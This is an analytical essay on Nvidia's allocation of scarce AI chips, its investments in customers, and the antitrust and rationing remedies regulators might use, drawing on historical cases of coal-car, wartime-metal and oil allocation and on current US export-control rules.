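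In a shortage, a threat to deliver fewer chips can strongly deter a customer from buying from Nvidia's rivals. Suppose a customer orders 100 chips from Nvidia at $40,000 each, and each is worth $60,000 to it. Nvidia delivers 85 if the customer buys only from Nvidia, but 60 if it also buys 10 equally good chips from AMD. The customer gains $1.7 million if it buys only from Nvidia. If it also buys from AMD, it gains $1.2 million from its Nvidia chips and needs another $500,000 from the AMD chips to do as well. AMD would have to sell them for $10,000 each, a quarter of Nvidia's price. The threat stops working when chips are plentiful and worth little more than Nvidia charges, because the customer then loses almost nothing by missing 25 of them.

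Shipment data alone may not show which of the two policies Nvidia is following. Amazon would receive the same number of chips whether Nvidia limited its supply because Amazon is large or because it makes its own Trainium chips. Investigators would need internal messages, or a comparison between similar customers that did and didn't buy rival chips.

The clearest report of Nvidia deliberately spreading chips among more customers concerns the revenue guarantee programme it introduced in July 2026. Nvidia told some cloud companies that they could rent chips only to customers it approved, and that it preferred several small AI companies to one large tenant, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters. Some cloud companies objected that they should choose their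 own customers. Nvidia employees worried about how much control the company was taking and whether this would attract the attention of antitrust authorities.

Nvidia reportedly paused some of the deals in August, though the *Wall Street Journal* report left the reason unclear. Nvidia denied pausing the programme and said the business model was still in place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

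This is better evidence that Nvidia wants to spread computing power than anything known about its deliveries. It also puts Nvidia in a weaker legal position, because Nvidia was choosing its customers' tenants as well as its own customers. European competition rules are especially strict about limits on whom a buyer may sell to. Nvidia's best defence is that it needs to approve the tenants because it would have to pay if they didn't. Several small tenants may each be riskier than one hyperscaler, but they are unlikely to all fail together.

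### When the supplier owns part of the customer

American merger law covers partial stakes as well as whole companies, and the leading case is about a supplier that owned part of its customer. Du Pont, a chemical company, bought 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and by the 1940s it supplied about two thirds of the carmaker's paints and finishes. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake was illegal because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. The court was concerned about competition among paint makers rather than among carmakers. Du Pont later had to sell the shares.

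On that reasoning, AMD has a stronger complaint about Nvidia's stake in OpenAI than Anthropic does. Nvidia's stakes in the largest labs are probably much smaller than 23 percent, but it can influence them in other ways. It has agreed to guarantee OpenAI's leases of computing infrastructure, and the Ohio campus can host only Nvidia's systems. A court could treat that condition as exclusive dealing that Nvidia obtained by guaranteeing the leases. It would then ask how much of the market the condition closes to competitors. OpenAI plans to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, which suggests that AMD can still sell to OpenAI.

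Neoclouds are more exposed because most don't design their own chips and have few other backers of Nvidia's size. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. The $170 billion figure is larger than Nvidia's disclosed guarantees, so it presumably includes other commitments. A neocloud that needs a guarantee for its next data centre may avoid AMD's chips even if Nvidia never asks it to. This makes it hard for an authority to prove that Nvidia imposed a condition.

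European regulators have less power to stop such investments in advance. The European Union's merger rules apply only when a buyer gains control of a company, so the European Commission could generally act only after Nvidia had misused a minority stake. Some national authorities, including Germany's, can review purchases of minority stakes.

### What could a regulator order?

The least intrusive remedy is to make Nvidia publish a binding allocation rule. The regulator would need to know little about individual orders, but it would have to choose or approve the rule, and a bad one could lock in current market shares. If Nvidia had to divide its chips in proportion to last year's purchases, a lab that bought 2 percent of the chips last year would get 2 percent again, even if it needed five times as many, and a new lab would get none. A first-come, first-served queue would leave room for newcomers,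 but it would favour companies rich enough to order years ahead.

Customers would also need a way to know whether Nvidia was following its rule. An independent auditor could check the order book, as the ombudsman did for De Beers's diamond sales. The auditor would need dates for each customer's orders, deliveries, site readiness and receipt of technical information. Nvidia could still favour a customer at a stage the auditor didn't examine, such as financing, and then use a clean report as a defence. If the auditor's data leaked, labs would see one another's plans, which might intensify the race. Still, an audit is the safest first step, because it doesn't change who gets chips and would provide evidence for or against stronger measures.

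A duty not to discriminate would go further, but the regulator would have to decide which customers are comparable. An order for a thousand chips differs from an order for a million in cost, risk and timing. If equal treatment meant filling the same percentage of every order, customers would inflate their orders. If it meant offering everyone the same financing, Nvidia might offer none, which would hurt neoclouds more than hyperscalers. According to the theory of foreclosure, a duty to offer identical contracts could also help a monopolist keep its prices high.

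A narrower duty would forbid Nvidia only from treating customers worse for buying from its competitors. Such a duty would resemble the limits in Intel's American settlements and avoid most of these problems. To enforce it, the regulator would need to know what each customer buys from AMD, Google and others. It should collect this information directly from customers rather than through Nvidia, which could use it to punish them.

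The most drastic remedy would separate investment from supply, either by making Nvidia sell its stakes and stop giving guarantees, or by keeping its investment staff apart from the people who allocate chips. Separating the staff would need constant supervision and would achieve little if the chief executive still oversaw both groups. A complete ban on stakes and guarantees would be easier to check, but labs and neoclouds would have to find the money elsewhere. Some might turn to Google or Amazon, as Anthropic did in its early years, and become dependent on a supplier that also competes with them. If Nvidia had to withdraw while chip rental prices were falling, the weakest neoclouds might close, and hyperscalers would be well placed to buy their chips.

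## What happened when governments did the rationing?

A regulator could go further than competition law allows and divide the scarce chips itself. The US government has divided railway cars among coal mines, metals among wartime agencies and crude oil among refiners, and it now controls which foreign companies can use advanced AI chips.

### Coal cars and the capacity of a mine

Coal mines in the early twentieth century could store little of what they dug, so they had to stop work when they ran out of empty railway cars. When cars were scarce, the railways therefore decided which mines operated, under rules set by the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator. In a 1922 Supreme Court opinion, Justice Louis Brandeis called the distribution of cars "a fertile field of controversy".

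Each mine had a rating, based largely on how many cars it could load in a day. One West Virginia mine had a rating of 11.5 fifty-ton cars in the spring of 1920. When there weren't enough cars, the railway divided them in proportion to the ratings, so if it had half as many cars as the ratings added up to, that mine could expect about 6 a day.

This gave owners a reason to enlarge their mines even though the railway couldn't carry more coal. Suppose a railway divides 100 cars a day, in proportion to capacity, among ten mines that can each load 20. Each mine gets 10. If one owner doubles a mine's capacity, its share rises to about 18 cars and the others drop to about 9. If all ten owners double capacity, each mine gets 10 again, and the railway still carries 100 cars a day from mines that could now fill 400. The owners had to pay for tunnels and machinery to claim a larger share, whereas a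 chip buyer can inflate an order at little cost.

The industry did end up with far too much capacity. In 1923 American mines produced about 565 million tons of bituminous coal, the ordinary industrial kind, while working an average of only 179 days. At that rate they could have produced about 950 million tons in 300 days. The rating rule was probably only part of the cause. High wartime prices had already led companies to open many new mines, and strikes in the unionised coalfields encouraged them to open others elsewhere.

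Some mines could also get more cars by connecting to a second railway. Without a limit, a mine rated at 10 cars could order 10 from each railway. If each railway filled half of its orders, the mine would get 10 cars, while a neighbour with the same rating on one line would get 5. One rule limited the total orders of a mine on two lines to 100 percent of its rating, but the ICC decided in 1921 that this was unfair to those mines, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1924.

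Large coal users, including railways, utilities and steel companies, also got around the rationing by reserving cars, some of which they owned, for the mines that supplied them. These "assigned" cars could keep a favoured mine busy while its neighbours stood idle. The ICC opened an investigation into the distribution rules in March 1921 (*Berwind-White Coal Mining Co. v. United States*, Thompson 1925). It later ordered railways to count assigned cars towards a mine's share and to give no mine more than that share. The order was due to take effect in March 1925, but a lower court set it aside, and the U.S. Supreme Court restored it only in 1927, in the *Assigned Car Cases*. The severe shortages of the early 1920s had ended by then. If a chip regulator took six years to settle a rule, the rule would arrive several generations of hardware too late.

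### Why wartime planners gave up on priorities

In the Second World War, American factories wanted more steel, copper and aluminium than the mills could supply. The government first tried priority ratings, which required mills to fill higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones, but nobody effectively limited how many orders could have the top rating. If a mill could make 100 tons and had top-rated orders for 150, the ratings couldn't determine which 50 tons should wait, and customers with lower ratings got nothing. Officials split the top grade, A-1, into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above them, but each new grade lost its value as more orders moved into it.

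Priorities also left programmes with unbalanced supplies of materials. A factory might get enough steel for 100 tanks but only enough copper for 60, so the steel for the other 40 would sit unused while a shipbuilder went without.

The Controlled Materials Plan gave out quantities instead of ranks. It came partly into operation on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Every quarter, the War Production Board divided the three metals among fourteen "claimant agencies", which included the War and Navy departments, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply. The plan worked roughly like this:

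1. Manufacturers told the agency they worked for how much of each metal its orders would need.
2. The agency added up these requirements and took them to the Board.
3. The Board compared all the agencies' requests with the expected supply, and cut programmes until they fitted.
4. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed some of it on to their subcontractors.

A contractor with an allotment of 100 tons could order no more than 100 tons from the mills. This let the Board keep total orders close to what the mills could make, which the priority system had never done.

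Makers of standard parts such as bearings and electric motors often couldn't tell which weapon a part would go into, so they applied to the Board directly. A chip regulator would have the same trouble telling how most of the supply would be used, because a cloud company can rent the same accelerator to a dozen customers in a month.

The planners also had to find out how much metal each programme needed. At the beginning of 1943 nobody had devised a way to do this, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution*. The article considered estimates by government agencies, the order books of producers such as Bethlehem Steel, and reports from every company that used the metals. Agencies had reason to ask for too much, and order books could include the same need twice. Reports from users were more direct, but the government had to collect and check thousands of them.

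The plan probably did more to stop factories from getting the wrong mixture of metals than to raise total output. Many historians give it much of the credit for America's wartime output, but the timing suggests a smaller role. Munitions production had already grown enormously under the old system and peaked in November 1943, only four months after the plan came fully into force.

The Board also had a clear goal, which made it easier to decide who should go without. Civilians were already giving up a great deal. The government decided in September 1942 to ration gasoline nationwide, and rationed shoes, meat and processed foods the following spring, according to *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, a chapter of a history of the war administration. Officials dividing chips among competing AI companies in peacetime would have no such agreement on a goal.

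### Sharing crude oil after the 1973 embargo

Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in October 1973. Federal price controls already kept most domestic crude oil cheaper than imports, so a refiner's costs depended heavily on which kind it could get. That November, Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, partly to protect small and independent refiners from the large oil companies.

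Early in 1974 the government made refiners with more crude than average for their capacity sell some to refiners with less. Sellers received a controlled price that could be lower than the cost of importing a replacement barrel, so large companies had less reason to import oil during the shortage. Officials soon changed the programme to make the 15 largest refiners supply limited amounts to smaller ones.

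Later that year the government added a system of entitlements to even out what refiners paid for oil. A refiner needed an entitlement for every barrel of cheap domestic oil it used, and the government issued entitlements in proportion to the total amount each refiner processed. Refiners with a lot of cheap oil had to buy entitlements from those that relied on imports.

In a hypothetical example, refiners process 40 barrels of domestic oil at $5 each and 60 imported barrels at $12. The average is $9.20, and after trading entitlements every refiner pays about that much per barrel. A refiner that imports another barrel for $12 receives about $2.80 in extra entitlements, so the barrel seems to cost it only $9.20. The other refiners bear the rest of the cost, because the same amount of cheap oil is now shared across one more barrel.

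The programme therefore subsidised imports, although Congress had acted in response to an embargo. *The Oil Entitlements Program and Its Effects on the Domestic Refining Industry* (Chapel, 1976) found evidence that refiners used more foreign crude and raised their output, while imports of finished products fell. Each refiner responded to its own lower apparent cost, so the industry refined more than was profitable for it as a whole. Joseph Kalt estimated in *The Economics and Politics of Oil Price Regulation* (1981) that the controls wasted billions of dollars over their lifetime, and that refiners kept more of the savings from cheap oil than consumers did.

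Small refiners, defined as companies that could refine no more than 175,000 barrels a day, received extra entitlements, and the bonus per barrel was largest for companies below 10,000. Investors responded by building tiny, simple refineries, many of which could make little gasoline. The number of American refineries rose from about 280 at the start of 1975 to 324 six years later. President Reagan ended the controls in January 1981, and 223 refineries were left by 1985. Demand for oil also fell in those years, so some of the closures would have happened anyway.

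The refiners' supporters sought help before the closures. In December 1980, nine months before the government's allocation powers were due to expire, the House Subcommittee on Energy and Power (1980) opened hearings on what should replace them. Independent refiners, which had no oil wells of their own, wanted a new programme to give them some of the cheaper crude whenever the spot market, where buyers pay the price of the day, ran short. Regulation's *Protection for Petroleum Refiners?* (1981) noted that these companies lost when spot crude was scarce but gained when it was abundant. They had kept those gains while asking for help with the losses. Supporters answered that independent refiners had always been able to find crude until producing countries began selling directly to other governments.

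AI start-ups that rent chips on short leases could make a similar request. They benefit when rents fall, as rents did in late 2026, and would have the most to gain from guaranteed access the next time rents rose.

### How Washington divides AI chips today

The US government uses export licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide which foreign companies can have accelerators, but it doesn't ration them among American companies. It came closest to a worldwide rationing plan with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have given most countries a quota, typically equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

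BIS limits China's supply partly by quantity. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider export licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case rather than normally refusing them. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. It must also limit its shipments to China and Macau to half of what it ships for use in the United States.

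An American laboratory has to test samples of the chips before they are exported, so the chips pass through the United States and incur a 25 percent duty (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The government thus earns money from sales that it restricts for security reasons. It may not be earning much, because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

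A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China, by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or renting them from a foreign data centre. BIS guidance from May 2026 covers foreign subsidiaries, which need a licence if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in China (Holland & Knight, 2026). The remote-access rule of 19 November covers renting. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

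Under this rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

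The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud can. Outside America, the exemption works against Nvidia's policy of helping smaller clouds, because it gives the hyperscalers an advantage that Nvidia can't offer their local rivals.

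None of these rules allocates chips based on a lab's safety record. The H200 rule requires buyers to screen their customers and limit who gets a trained model, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the model is dangerous. A Chinese lab that tests its models carefully faces the same limits as a careless one, and an American lab can keep buying chips after a serious accident.

### Should American buyers come first?

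In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025), that would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. A company that wanted to sell these chips to China or certain other countries would first have to publish the price and quantity. American buyers would then have 15 business days to take some or all of the chips on the same terms. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, and that it didn't expect the sale to create a backlog. BIS would have to refuse any licence application without these certifications.

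During a general shortage, the backlog condition could amount to a ban, because Nvidia might be unable to certify that no American customer was waiting for chips. The condition also refers to "requests" rather than paid orders, and a request is much easier to make, so an American company could keep chips from a Chinese competitor by asking for more than it needed. The bill left BIS to define what counted as a backlog.

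Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objected instead that foreign customers would negotiate less seriously if an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute. That might reduce what they were willing to pay. The article also argued that the bill's vague language would let officials second-guess whether a seller had complied.

In 2025, Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill*, 2025). Nvidia and the White House had both opposed the Act (Transport Topics, *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*). A House version went to committee in October 2025 and had made no progress by April 2026 (LegisLetter, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*). But the January 2026 licence rule kept part of the idea by requiring sellers to certify that exports to China won't delay American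 orders.

Congress has since moved towards stricter limits rather than rules on who gets chips first. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three other bills to the new defence bill, as Faisal reported. His was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, which Congress still has to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor stocks of them abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

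### What a chip regulator could learn

In all of these cases, buyers or sellers could respond to the yardstick as well as to the shortage.

| What the government rationed | Yardstick | How to get more | Cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal cars | Capacity of the mine | Dig a bigger mine | Idle mines |
| Metals, before 1943 | Priority rating | Get a higher rating | Ratings lose their meaning |
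| Metals, from 1943 | Stated requirements | Overstate them | Unused metal in stock |
| Crude oil | Size of the refiner | Build a very small refinery | Inefficient refineries |
| Chips for China | Performance of the chip | Design one just below the limit | Weaker chips |
| Remote access | Computing power at linked sites | Keep sites separate | Smaller clusters |

Nvidia has already responded to the limit on chip performance by designing weaker chips for China. One of them, the A800, matched the restricted A100's processing speed, but its connections to other chips were slow enough to put it below the limit. Companies are only beginning to respond to the remote-access rule, but Morrison Foerster has already advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Ten unconnected data centres with 700 H200s each would all be below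 the threshold. They would be poor for training one large model but good for running finished ones.

The wartime plan coped best with this kind of gaming because it limited total claims to the metal available, though an agency that exaggerated its needs could still take metal from another agency. The harm also depends on what buyers do to get a larger share. If a regulator gave out chips in proportion to finished data-centre space, companies would have a reason to put up empty buildings, much as mine owners enlarged their pits.

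It is less certain that protected buyers persist. The best evidence that they do is the oil programme, because small refiners multiplied under it and asked for new help as it ended. Excess coal mines also outlasted the shortage of rail cars, but mainly because their owners had already paid for them. The Controlled Materials Plan is evidence against persistence. It ended with the Second World War, when the armed forces, its main beneficiaries, no longer needed so much metal, and the government revived it for the Korean War only when shortages returned.

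The difference seems to be whether a company's business depends on its allocation. Many neoclouds would be in the refiners' position if a regulator guaranteed them chips, and hyperscalers have a similar reason to defend their exemption from the new licensing rules abroad. An expiry date would help, as it did with oil, because Congress would have to vote again to continue the protection.

Rationing has to start with good data on orders and stocks, but the older cases show that data isn't enough. The ICC had a rating for every mine, and federal officials received regular reports on what refiners processed and paid, but this information couldn't make up for allocating supplies by a bad measure. The metals planners had a better rule, and they could apply it only because they learned what each programme needed.

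American officials lack much of this information about chips. For H200 licences, they rely on the exporter to certify that no American order will wait, though BIS can check. To check properly, they would need to see the order book, including which orders customers had paid for and which they could cancel. Information about stocks of chips is improving faster. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The requirement doesn't cover neoclouds inside the United States, so a regulator that counted only unfilled orders could miss idle chips there.
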